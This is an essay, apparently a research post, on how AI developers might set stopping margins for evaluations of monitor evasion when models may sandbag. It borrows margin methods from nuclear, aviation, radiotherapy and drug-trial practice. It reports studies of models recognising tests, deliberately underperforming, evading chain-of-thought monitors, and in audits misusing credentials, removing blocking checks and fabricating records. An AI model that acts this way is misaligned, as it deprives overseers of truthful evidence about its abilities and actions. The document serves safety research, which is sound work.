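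In practice the change is gradual. Suppose sandbagging is as hard to catch as any other evasion, and the developer runs three independent checks. A model at 40 would get past all three 6% of the time, and a model at 90 would 73% of the time.

If an honest model leaps over the whole margin, the next test reveals it and the developer halts late. If a sandbagging model makes the same leap, the developer may never halt. The stopping point therefore works only if a test catches the model between the stopping point and the threshold, while its score still tracks its ability. To guarantee this, the margin has to satisfy

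largest jump between checks < threshold − stopping point

with everything in rating points. Moving the stopping point from 20 to 10 widens the margin from about 240 points to about 380. That rules out an unnoticed crossing if the largest possible jump is 300 points, but not if it is 500. No practical margin would have covered GPT-6 Astra's jump against a monitor that read only its reasoning.

Before each stage of training, the developer therefore has to decide whether to halt, based on how far the model could rise during that stage. Suppose the next stage could multiply the odds of evasion by eight, about as much as the last step in the CoT-Control scores. A model that starts at 9 could reach 44, which is still below the threshold, so the developer can believe a low score afterwards. But a model that starts at 20 could reach 67, and a low score would then be very weak evidence. The developer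 can trust each score only if it could trust the one before, so the first score has to come from a model so weak that nobody thinks it could have fooled the tests.

If that chain breaks, the disagreement about scheming returns. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the latest model has crossed the threshold, and let *w* be the chance that a model above the threshold would sandbag successfully. Assume that models below the threshold always score low, and that models above it score high unless they sandbag. Then

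*P*(crossed | low score) = 0.3*w* / (0.3*w* + 0.7)

Someone who sets *w* at 1% gets a 0.4% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, while someone who sets it at 50% gets 18%. A rule based on capability was supposed to make this disagreement irrelevant, but it does so only while no jump in capability can exceed the margin.

### How often models recognise tests

A model that always hid its abilities would be of little use, so to sandbag successfully, a model has to tell tests from ordinary use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. 凤凰网 reported that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this in 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-deployment tests.

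The 29% and 96% figures come from different tests, so the increase isn't a trend. Raising the possibility of a test is also different from correctly identifying one. A model that raises it in nearly every run might raise it just as often during real work.

OpenAI compared six models on a safety test and in similar real use of Codex, its coding tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use. Each model therefore made such remarks between about 2 and 18 times as often in the test.

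If a model hid its abilities whenever it suspected a test, it would sometimes mistake ordinary work for a test and underperform there too. People might notice that it had failed at something it could normally do, which would help the developer detect the behavior.

In December 2026, OpenAI explained that each generation of models recognises tests more easily than the last, and that an environment that seems realistic to one may look artificial to the next. Evaluators therefore can't build a realistic test once and keep using it. Even simulations built from real, anonymised conversations can contain inconsistencies that models notice.

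Counts of written remarks also miss any recognition that the model doesn't write down. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists two limitations of that assessment, among others. Evaluation awareness might go undetected, and capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which could take a model past a safety margin in one step.

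### From recognising a test to failing it on purpose

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), who ran the six-model study, found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance. But performance shifted substantially in one direction when they told the model the test's true purpose, and in the other when they gave a false one.

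The test measured whether models respected warnings. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed this correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in their material. All six models behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, so the test made them look less safe than they were. However, Hsu and Arnesen could only approximately match test cases to real ones.

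This is less reassuring for tests of evasion capability, because evaluators normally start by telling the model to get past a monitor. That instruction would reveal what they were measuring to a model inclined to sandbag.

One newer model did behave differently when told it was being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's models in a honeypot where they could cheat on a task. Adding a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed Claude Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

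Anthropic uses interpretability tools to look for cases where a model's awareness of a test shapes a substantive choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found evidence of this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. This matters because a model that cheats less when it notices a test creates a different problem from one that hides what it can do.

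None of these results is a confirmed case of a model hiding an ability on its own initiative. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that it had no evidence of them attempting it spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026). *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes a related test of four frontier models acting as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, which found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research.

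Both findings predate the newest models. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning. If newer models write down less of their reasoning, finding no spontaneous sandbagging in them will be weaker evidence that it isn't happening.

A model could also underperform without any hidden aim. Kumari reports that Anthropic gives two broad reasons for sandbagging. A model might have a misaligned motive, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing monitoring, or it might be reluctant to behave dishonestly. Reluctance is a particular problem for evasion tests because they ask the model to deceive someone. A very honest model might make a half-hearted attempt and get a low score. It would be safe as it stood, but anyone who later trained away its reluctance would have a model that was much better at evasion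 than its score suggested.

### Trying to catch a sandbagger

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could tell sandbagging models from honest ones. A red team prepared five models and password-locked two of them to perform well below their ability on some tests. The other three were benign, although the red team could give them odd habits to mislead the auditors. The auditors, a blue team of three or four people, then had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

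The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labeling all three benign models as sandbaggers. With up to 80 more hours and the ability to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

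With so few models and a single blue team, the game can't provide a reliable detection rate. The red team also trained the sandbagging directly into the models, so the models didn't need to reason about it. This makes them harder to catch than a model that plans its sandbagging in writing, where auditors can read the plan.

Training gave the most useful result. When the researchers trained the sandbagging models on just one correct answer to a test question, they regained their full performance. The same training sometimes improved the benign models too, so a higher score didn't prove a model had been sandbagging.

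These false alarms matter much less for a stopping rule than for an audit, because the developer doesn't need to know why a score was low. It can train a copy of every model on a few demonstrations, test both the original and the copy, and use the higher score. If a benign model improves, the training has removed some of the ordinary elicitation gap, which the developer wanted to do anyway.

However, the demonstrations have to come from a test on which the models are sandbagging. Training on other tests didn't restore the hidden performance, and neither did training the models not to refuse requests. This is a problem for evasion tests, where good demonstrations are scarce. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked abilities may be easier to restore than abilities a model hides because of its own goals.

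### When the supervisors are weaker than the model

Correct answers will be harder to find once models know more than the people testing them. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes how Ryd and colleagues studied this situation. Their red team trained an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to give plausible but wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when instructed to. The red team knew how the blue team would train the model and could prepare for that training.

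The blue team tried to recover the model's ability in olympiad mathematics, science and programming. It had ten verified answers and two weaker models as supervisors, GPT-4o-mini and the even weaker Llama 3.1-8B. The team could train the model to imitate the supervisors' answers, or reward it for answers that a supervisor judged good.

| Training method | Share of true ability recovered |
|---|---|
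| Imitate GPT-4o-mini | 85–94% |
| Imitate Llama 3.1-8B | 40% in mathematics |
| Imitate ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Rewards alone | Almost none in most mathematics runs |
| Imitation, then rewards | 88–99%, even with Llama 3.1-8B |
| Imitation, then rewards, when the model can tell training from deployment (Llama 3.1-8B) | 36% in mathematics, 60% in science |

Rewards alone failed because the model learned to convince the weak supervisor instead of getting the answers right. Basing rewards on only the ten verified answers also failed, because the model produced too few correct answers to reward. Training the model by imitation first disrupted the sandbagging, so rewards could then reinforce correct answers.

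The last row is the most worrying for a stopping rule. Suppose the same recovery rates applied to evasion, and a sandbagging model would score zero without this training. With 88% recovery, a model at the threshold of 50 would score 44, and the developer would halt. With 36% recovery, it would score 18, just below the stopping point, and the developer would continue scaling.

In general, the developer halts if

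share recovered × *m* ≥ stopping point

With a stopping point of 20, training has to recover at least 40% of the ability of a model at the threshold. With a stopping point of 10, recovering 20% is enough. A wider margin can therefore help even after a model has jumped past the threshold, if training recovers some of the ability the model is hiding. If the model hides all of its ability and training recovers none of it, the width of the margin makes no difference.

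The figures come from short questions with single answers, and the red team had trained the model to sandbag in a fairly narrow way. The Decoder notes that a misaligned model would have many more opportunities for subtle sabotage in long programming or research tasks. Evasion tests can be more like those tasks than like a mathematics quiz, so recovery may be worse on them. As models get better at recognising where they are, it will also become harder to keep them in the conditions that gave Ryd and colleagues their best results.

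### Signals that are harder to fake

A developer could also rely on measurements over which the model has less control.

| Signal | Why a model would find it hard to fake | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer measures it without asking the model to do anything | Better designs and training methods that improve evasion with the same compute |
| Perplexity during training | Training pushes the model to predict text as well as it can | Evasion skills that grow faster than general ability |
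| Coding and other general scores | Poor work would also show up in everyday use | A model that underperforms only on tests of dangerous skills |
| Evasion score after training on demonstrations | Training can restore hidden performance | Tasks without good demonstrations, and models that can tell training from deployment |
| Probes of internal activity | The model may have little control over it | Models unlike those used to develop the probes; benign quirks can also cause false alarms |
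| Monitoring in real use | The model can't treat every task as a test | Abilities that the model never uses, and misbehaviour that gets past the monitor |

Training compute offers the strongest protection against sandbagging, because nothing the model does on a test changes how much compute was used to train it. But compute doesn't measure the ability to evade tests, so the developer has to use earlier models whose scores it still trusts to estimate how much compute would bring a model to the threshold. That estimate could be badly wrong, because evasion-related skills have sometimes risen sharply from one release to the next. A compute limit is more useful for restricting how far the developer goes beyond its last trustworthy test than for showing where the threshold is.

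Perplexity and general scores respond to better algorithms, which compute alone does not, but they don't measure evasion either.

According to Kumari, Anthropic plans to keep some safety arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, including ones based on monitoring after deployment. OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. Infobae reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user. Such findings are good reasons to act, but an audit that finds nothing can't show that a model lacks the ability to evade detection, because the model may not have used that ability.

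No signal in the table is enough by itself, so a cautious developer would use several and halt as soon as any of them raises an alarm. Suppose there are four signals, each with a 50% chance of catching a sandbagging model that has crossed the threshold and a 5% chance of causing a needless halt. If they are independent, the chance that at least one catches the model is 94%, and the chance of a needless halt is 19%.

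If all four signals are behavioural tests, a model that recognises one may recognise them all. They would then fail together, and the chance of catching the model might be no better than 50%. Adding a compute limit to one behavioural test could therefore help more than adding three similar tests.

The software that runs the tests can also be a shared point of failure. IAPS notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug their own evaluation infrastructure, and warns that a misaligned model could sabotage such infrastructure. Several scores might then be wrong for the same reason. A developer would have to check which models had worked on the systems that produce the scores before treating them as independent.

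### Would weaker models give themselves away first?

A more hopeful argument is that sandbagging is hard to do well. A model has to recognise the test, produce a believable result and stay consistent across repeated tests without revealing its intention. Weaker models should do this badly, so developers should catch some clumsy attempts before stronger models can sandbag convincingly. They could treat the first confirmed attempt as a reason to halt, whatever the model's evasion score.

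There is some evidence for this. Before their main game, Taylor and colleagues ran a trial game with simpler sandbagging models. Methods based on reading transcripts and prompting mostly worked, though one sandbagger went undetected. In the March 2026 study that Business Standard described, models had very little control over their written reasoning, which should have made a plan to underperform hard to conceal.

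But a weak model might be capable of a clumsy attempt and not be inclined to make one. That inclination could first appear in a later model that is already skilled. Developers who see clumsy attempts might also train models not to make them, which could leave only the attempts that their tools fail to detect. The clumsy stage also has to last long enough for a test to fall within it. The margin already depends on the same assumption that jumps are small, so this argument doesn't provide separate protection against a sudden leap.

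Evaluators can tell each model to sandbag and measure how well it hides this, as OpenAI did with its multiple-choice questions, instead of waiting for a spontaneous attempt. Astra's results suggest that models have already passed the stage where their sandbagging is clumsy enough for a monitor that reads only their reasoning to catch. A developer could still look for such a stage with stronger tools.

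A model could deliberately fail this test too, but it would already have to be good at sandbagging to do so unnoticed. A low score is therefore much more convincing from a model only slightly stronger than a predecessor that clearly couldn't sandbag than from one far stronger than any tested before.

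## How do engineers set margins when they can measure the danger line?

Most engineers never face sandbagging. Uranium, steel and tumours don't behave differently because someone is measuring them, and engineers can usually find by experiment where the danger begins. They still leave margins because their measurements and calculations have other kinds of error, several of which resemble the errors in evasion tests.

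### Nuclear criticality: an allowance for unknown errors

Factories that make reactor fuel have to process and store uranium without accidentally starting a chain reaction. Engineers track the danger with the multiplication factor, *k*, the ratio of neutrons a system produces to those it loses through absorption and leakage. A chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and sustains itself if *k* is 1, at which point the system is "critical".

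Engineers usually calculate *k* with a computer program. They measure its error by running it on critical experiments, which are laboratory arrangements that scientists have brought to a *k* of almost exactly 1. If the program gives 0.99 on average, it underestimates *k* by 0.01. Engineers call this average error the program's bias and assume the program makes a similar error on similar systems in the factory.

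The highest *k* that a calculation may show is then

limit = 1 − bias − uncertainty in the bias − administrative margin − margin for gaps in the experiments

Here the bias is the amount by which the program underestimates *k*. If the program overestimates *k*, engineers normally set the bias to zero instead of raising the limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* works through an example with 25 experiments.

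| What engineers subtract | Amount | Limit so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.00017 | 0.99983 |
| Uncertainty in the bias | 0.02421 | 0.97562 |
| Administrative margin | 0.02 | 0.95562 |
| Margin for going beyond the range of the experiments | 0.03 | 0.92562 |

The program's results are almost exactly right on average, but the limit is more than 0.07 below the danger line. About two thirds of that distance comes from the last two rows, which depend largely on engineering judgement.

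The second row comes from multiplying the spread of the results, 0.01056, by 2.292. This factor gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of such results would lie above 0.97562. The factor would be 2.911 with 10 experiments and 2.065 with 50, so engineers can slowly narrow the margin by collecting more data.

If the results don't follow a bell curve, engineers can use the lowest result instead, which takes 59 experiments for the same assurance. A developer also needs 59 clean runs to bound a model's evasion rate at 5%, because the same equation applies.

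The administrative margin covers errors that engineers haven't identified or can't quantify. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2006), the industry has called it the "arbitrary margin". For typical plants handling low-enriched uranium, the kind most power reactors use, regulators have generally accepted 0.05 without a detailed justification. A smaller value needs more evidence, and the margin should never fall below 0.02.

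Engineers use that minimum because physicists generally don't know the nuclear data behind the calculations to better than 1–2%, and errors occasionally found in established computer programs have changed *k* by about as much. US federal regulations (eCFR) also use 0.95 as the limit for racks of fresh reactor fuel flooded with pure water.

Some companies tried to justify their administrative margin by showing that it gave a stricter limit than a second statistical method. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejects this argument, because the comparison can't account for errors that both methods leave out. Its reviewers instead consider how closely the experiments resemble the factory's systems and how cautious the engineers' other assumptions are. They also have to resist some commercial pressure, since a smaller margin can let a factory store and process more material.

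The administrative margin is like an allowance for evasion methods that nobody has thought of. One of Hubinger's critics worried that tests would give people false confidence about such gaps. Nuclear regulators have a partial answer, which is to base an allowance for unknown errors on the size of earlier ones. But surprises in AI testing have been much larger than 1–2%. METR reduced its estimate of how much readable reasoning helps monitors from more than 50 percentage points to 28, and GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied 24-fold depending on how cheating was treated.

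AI developers also have no equivalent of a critical experiment, which would be a model known to be exactly at the evasion threshold. Password-locked models come closest, but the testing error measured on them may differ from the error for a model that hides its abilities without having been deliberately trained to.

### Going beyond the experiments

The bias can change with the type of system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods* (2025) gives an example based on 180 experiments with uranium-233, in which the program's error depends on the energy of the neutrons that cause fission. The highest energy in the experiments was about 10 electronvolts.

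| Neutron energy (electronvolts) | Bias plus its uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.024 |
| 50 (beyond the experiments) | 0.046 |

The allowance nearly triples, even before engineers subtract an administrative margin. A developer who estimates a new model's elicitation gap from older models is also extrapolating, and should widen the margin the more the new model differs from those that evaluators have studied. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally expects new experiments when an extrapolation goes more than 10% beyond the data. AI developers can't easily run such experiments, because nobody can study a more capable model until someone has trained it.

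Sometimes a factory uses a material that is missing from the experiments, such as boron, which absorbs neutrons. Physicists know the relevant data for boron to within about 2%, but the 2025 guidance suggests calculating the effect of a 10% error and subtracting that from the limit. It says the fivefold increase is "purely arbitrary and was chosen because it is easy to defend". When the evidence is thin, a deliberately excessive allowance can be easier to justify than a precise one.

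Critical experiments can also share fuel or equipment, which makes their results less independent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges that the standard formulas ignore this, so they understate the uncertainty. Evasion tasks have the same problem when they involve the same blind spot in a monitor.

### A low reading can still be dangerous

A tank of dry uranium oxide powder can have a *k* far below 1 but become critical if someone adds water. Natural uranium in ordinary water can have a *k* close to 1 but never reach it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore distinguishes between how far *k* is from 1 and how much the physical conditions would have to change before the system became critical.

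The same distinction applies to evasion scores. GPT-5 was like the dry powder because its score against METR's monitors rose from 20 to 48 when the monitors could no longer read its reasoning.

Nuclear engineers build part of the safety margin into the design of the system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 72.124 Criteria for nuclear criticality safety* requires spent fuel systems to be designed so that an accident is possible only after at least two unlikely, independent changes. An AI developer could similarly require a model to stay below the evasion threshold even if any one detection tool fails. It would be hard to show that the tools fail independently, since one change to the model's architecture might weaken several at once.

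### Guard bands: who gets the benefit of the doubt?

Manufacturers often know the danger line exactly, because it is written in the specification. Suppose a shaft must be no more than 10.00 mm thick, and the gauge has a standard uncertainty of 0.01 mm. A shaft that measures 10.00 mm has about a 50% chance of being too thick.

JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from a joint committee of international standards organisations, explains how to reduce this risk with a guard band. A part passes only if its measurement is inside the limit by at least

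guard band = *r* × *U*

where *U* is usually twice the standard uncertainty and *r* depends on how much risk people will accept. ILAC-G8, guidance for testing laboratories that an international accreditation body revised in 2019, compares several choices. The table applies four of them to the shaft, assuming that errors follow a bell curve and that nobody knows anything about the shaft beforehand.

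| Guard band | Highest measurement that passes | Chance that a shaft with that measurement is too thick |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.000 mm | 50% |
| 0.83*U* | 9.983 mm | 5% |
| *U* | 9.980 mm | 2.3% |
| 1.5*U* | 9.970 mm | 0.1% |

A wider band protects the buyer but makes the manufacturer throw away more good shafts. With a band of *U*, a shaft that is really 9.98 mm thick fails about half the time. Laboratories therefore have to agree on the rule with their customers before they test.

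A guard band can also lie outside the limit, so that a reading slightly over the limit doesn't count as a violation. JCGM 106 gives the example of a police speed check with an uncertainty of 2%. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, the police would need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding.

The same choice arises with evasion scores. Suppose the threshold is 50 and a test has a standard error of 5 points, so *U* is 10. A developer who must show that the model is below the threshold would stop at 40, while one who stops only after someone shows that the model is above it would continue to 60. The two could stop 20 points apart even if they used the same test and agreed about its accuracy.

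Guard bands suit sampling noise, which evaluators can estimate from the number of runs and how much the results vary. A laboratory's stated uncertainty covers more than noise, because the laboratory can also calibrate its gauge against an object of known size. Evaluators have no reference model for calibrating an evasion test. If they calculate *U* only from the standard error, the guard band will leave out the elicitation gap and sandbagging, both of which could be much larger than the noise. A model may also receive better tools after it passes, whereas a shaft stays the same thickness.

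### Aircraft: stronger than the expected load

Aircraft designers start with the limit load, the largest load they expect the aircraft to meet in service. Section 25.303 of the US aviation regulations normally requires a safety factor of 1.5 for large airliners. If the limit load on a wing joint is 100 kilonewtons, the joint must be able to carry 150. A related rule requires the structure to hold this higher load for at least three seconds without failing.

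The aircraft regulation sets the safety factor at 1.5 without deriving it. The usual explanation is that the number came from the common aluminium alloys of the 1930s, which broke at roughly 1.5 times the stress that began to bend them permanently. The factor now provides a reserve for unusually severe loads, mistakes in the stress calculations and differences between individual aircraft. Much of the evidence that 1.5 is enough comes from decades of flying.

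Designers need a separate margin for the material, since pieces of the same alloy vary in strength. If the failure of one part could destroy the structure's integrity, Section 25.613 requires them to use a strength that at least 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence. If other parts could safely take over the load, 90% is enough.

The calculation resembles the one for nuclear bias:

design strength = average strength − factor × standard deviation

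Suppose the samples have an average strength of 500 megapascals and a standard deviation of 10. The table shows the design strength for a part whose failure could destroy the structure's integrity.

| Samples tested | Factor | Design strength (megapascals) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.98 | 460 |
| 30 | 3.06 | 469 |
| 100 | 2.68 | 473 |
| Unlimited | 2.33 | 477 |

A designer gives up 17 megapascals of usable strength by testing only ten samples. If the strengths don't follow a bell curve, the designer can use the weakest of 299 samples. A developer needs the same number of clean runs to bound an evasion rate at 1%.

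Manufacturers can then check their calculations by breaking a full-size wing. In 1995, a Boeing 777 test wing broke at 1.54 times the limit load. In 2006, an Airbus A380 test wing broke at about 1.45 times, slightly below the requirement, and Airbus strengthened the design.

The material rule accounts for variation between samples, as error bars do for variation between test runs. The 1.5 factor is more like an allowance for capability a model gains after a test, because it helps protect the structure against conditions worse than the designers expected.

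However, dividing an evasion threshold by 1.5 would not give a consistent margin. A threshold of 50 would give a stopping point of 33, about 120 rating points lower, while a threshold of 20 would give 13, only about 84 points lower. Both margins are also small compared with some recent jumps in AI capability. On CoT-Control, GPT-6 Astra rated more than 360 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas the loads on an airliner don't increase eightfold from one model to the next.

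Developers can imitate the wing test by giving a model weaker and weaker monitors until it evades one. But this works only if the model tries to evade them and evaluators have another way of knowing what it did. They need that other way because an evasion the monitor misses looks the same as a clean test, whereas anyone can see a broken wing.

### Radiotherapy: errors that repeat

Radiotherapy teams usually treat a tumour over many sessions. They aim the radiation slightly beyond its edges, because organs move and patients never lie in exactly the same position each time. Too narrow a margin may leave part of the tumour with too little radiation, but widening it damages more healthy tissue.

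Marcel van Herk and colleagues at the Netherlands Cancer Institute published a widely used formula in *The Probability of Correct Target Dosage* (2000):

margin = 2.5Σ + 0.7σ

Σ is the standard deviation of the systematic errors, which stay the same for one patient throughout treatment. They can arise if an organ was in an unusual position during the planning scan. σ is the standard deviation of the random errors, which change from session to session. If both are 3 mm, the margin is 7.5 + 2.1 = 9.6 mm. Adding this margin around a spherical target with a 20 mm radius more than triples the volume the team has to irradiate.

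Random errors move the target left one day and right the next, so over many sessions they mostly blur the edge of the dose. A systematic error moves the target the same way every time, so the same part of the tumour may get less than its full dose throughout treatment. This is why systematic error (Σ) counts for more than three times as much as random error (σ).

The formula is designed to give 90% of patients at least 95% of the prescribed dose throughout the target, so the margin may be too narrow for the other 10%. The 2.5 comes from the systematic errors. If they follow the same bell curve in all three dimensions, 90% of patients have a total displacement of no more than 2.5Σ. The 0.7 approximates the extra margin needed for the blurring, and it is small partly because radiation beams already have soft edges.

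Halving the systematic error in the example reduces the margin from 9.6 to about 5.9 mm, while halving the random error reduces it only to about 8.6 mm. In evasion tests, the elicitation gap is a systematic error and sampling noise is a random one. More runs reduce the noise, but they don't close the gap if every run uses the same poor prompt. A developer who has already done several hundred independent runs will therefore probably gain more by improving elicitation than by doing several hundred more.

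The exact weights don't apply to AI models, because they depend on the shape of the dose and on the body's three dimensions. Van Herk's systematic errors can also point in any direction, and the formula assumes that they average about zero across patients. Elicitation gaps all make models look weaker than they are, so a developer would first have to add the average gap and then allow for how much it varies between models.

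Hospitals can estimate both kinds of error by scanning many patients repeatedly. AI evaluators have far fewer models to compare, and they can't directly measure a model's true ability.

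## How do fields set margins when the danger line cannot be tested directly?

Engineers can load a test wing until it breaks, or bring uranium to the edge of a chain reaction in a laboratory, but some fields have to stay away from the danger line even when trying to find it. Doctors can't poison healthy volunteers to learn how much of a new drug is too much, and fisheries managers can't find a stock's limit without overfishing it. AI developers are in a similar position because they have no model known to be exactly at the evasion threshold.

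### From animals to the first human dose

Before people take a new drug, researchers give it to animals. The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005), guidance from the US medicines regulator, explains how to turn the results into a first dose for healthy volunteers. Researchers begin with the highest dose that caused no significant increase in harmful effects. They then convert it to a human equivalent according to body surface area, which usually means dividing the dose per kilogram by 12.3 for mice, 6.2 for rats, 3.1 for monkeys or 1.8 for dogs. Finally, they divide by a safety factor:

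highest first dose = harmless animal dose / (species factor × safety factor)

Suppose rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram and dogs tolerate 20. The human equivalents are about 8 and 11. The FDA recommends using the lower figure unless one species is known to be a better guide to people. Dividing 8 by the default safety factor of 10 gives a maximum first dose of 0.8 milligrams per kilogram.

The factor of 10 is a convention, like the factor of 1.5 for aircraft. It allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and for harms that are hard to detect in animals, such as headaches. The FDA advises a larger factor if the harm is severe or irreversible, comes without warning signs, or rises steeply with the dose. A drug that acts on a new target may also need a larger factor.

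Researchers can use a smaller safety factor if they explain why. In slides on first human trials, Toerner describes a drug with a human equivalent dose of about 400 milligrams and a proposed starting dose of 100 milligrams. The factor of 4 was acceptable because the drug belonged to a well-understood class, the animal studies had lasted much longer than the planned trial, and doctors could monitor and reverse the likely side effects.

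Evasion has most of the features that call for a larger safety factor. There is no warning when a model gets past its monitor, the consequences might be irreversible, and evasion scores can rise steeply. But a safety factor of any size helps only if the earlier tests provide information about the danger.

### A factor of 160 that failed

In March 2006, the company TeGenero tested TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system's T cells, on people for the first time. In *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, Sims reconstructs how the dose compared with the results in monkeys.

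| Step | Dose (milligrams per kilogram) |
|---|---|
| Harmless in monkeys | 50 |
| Human equivalent | 16 |
| After dividing by the default factor of 10 | 1.6 |
| Given to the volunteers | 0.1 |

The volunteers' dose was 500 times smaller than the dose the monkeys had tolerated, and 160 times smaller than the human equivalent of that dose. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that six men received the drug and two received a placebo, with the infusions 10 minutes apart. Within 90 minutes, all six treated men had a violent inflammatory reaction, and within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damage to their lungs and kidneys. All of them survived, though one spent 21 days in intensive care.

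Regulators found no contamination and no error in how the drug had been made or given. The monkey tests had poorly predicted how people would react, for reasons that took years to work out. TGN1412 attaches to CD28, a molecule on T cells. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that the outer part of CD28 is identical in people and the monkeys studied, and that the antibody attached to both in a similar way. But the monkeys' T cells did not produce the calcium signal that normally accompanies activation.

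According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, the reaction came from effector memory T cells, immune cells left over from earlier infections. These cells carry CD28 in people but not in the monkeys, which nobody knew in 2006. *Living in LALA land*, a later review, adds that researchers may have underestimated the role of another part of the antibody, which attaches to other cells. The difference between species may therefore not fully explain the reaction.

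If a test animal can't have a reaction that people can have, even a very high dose may not cause it, so dividing that dose by 10, or even by 500, doesn't show what is safe for people. An evasion test has the same weakness if it leaves out the way a model would evade detection. A model might fail every side task that requires visible actions and still be good at silent computation, or it might be deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). In either case, setting the stopping point at a small fraction of the threshold would not make the low score informative.

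*TGN1412*, a review of the case, argues that a slight release of inflammatory signals in the monkeys should have prompted more caution before the trial, and that researchers had done too few tests on human cells. Sims shows that a short calculation would also have raised concern. For a 70-kilogram man, the dose was 7 milligrams in about 2.5 litres of blood plasma, enough to occupy about 90% of the CD28 molecules on his T cells. That level might be acceptable for a drug that blocks its target, but TGN1412 activated CD28.

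Sims recommends choosing the first dose using both the animal results and an estimate of the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect, known as the MABEL. For TGN1412, keeping receptor occupancy at about 10% gives a dose of 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, a hundredth of what the volunteers received. Researchers would have needed a safety factor of 16,000 to get that dose from the monkey results.

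The equivalent for AI would be to look for the lowest level of skill at which evasion might begin to work and the highest level at which tests have found no problem. One such skill is a model's control over its written reasoning. This control had already risen sharply in GPT-5.6 Sol, one release before GPT-6 Astra could usually get past a monitor that read only its reasoning, so a developer tracking it could have had an early warning.

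This approach would also cause some needless halts, since greater control over reasoning hasn't always made models better at evasion. It also depends on understanding the mechanism, and Sims warns that there is no simple algorithm for calculating a MABEL. In later laboratory work, human blood cells reacted to TGN1412 only when researchers presented it in a suitable way, such as fixing it to a plastic surface, so even tests on the right species could have missed the danger.

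The timing of the doses was a separate mistake. The first severe headaches began about 50 minutes after infusion, when most of the volunteers had already received the drug. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reports that a British government expert group later recommended giving the first dose of such drugs to one person and waiting for any reaction before treating others. This could have spared the other five volunteers, though not the first. The equivalent for an AI developer is to pause training at a checkpoint until its tests are complete.

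### Raising the dose in cancer trials

After choosing a safe first dose, doctors have to increase it. Early trials of cancer drugs usually involve patients, and doctors often assume that higher doses will work better. They look for the maximum tolerated dose, at which a chosen share of patients, often around 30%, would have side effects too severe to accept.

*Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials* explains that doctors raise the dose gradually because some unknown part of the dose range will be too toxic. In a common scheme, the dose first rises by 100%, then by 67%, 50%, 40% and 33%. These percentages get smaller as the dose approaches the level where harm is likely.

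The traditional "3+3" rule decides when to take the next step. Doctors treat three patients and raise the dose if none has a severe side effect. If one does, they treat three more and raise the dose only if all three are well. Otherwise they stop. The rule is simple, but it allows more risk than it might seem to. If a dose harms half of all patients, the chance of passing it and moving to a higher one is

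0.5³ + 3 × 0.5³ × 0.5³ ≈ 17%

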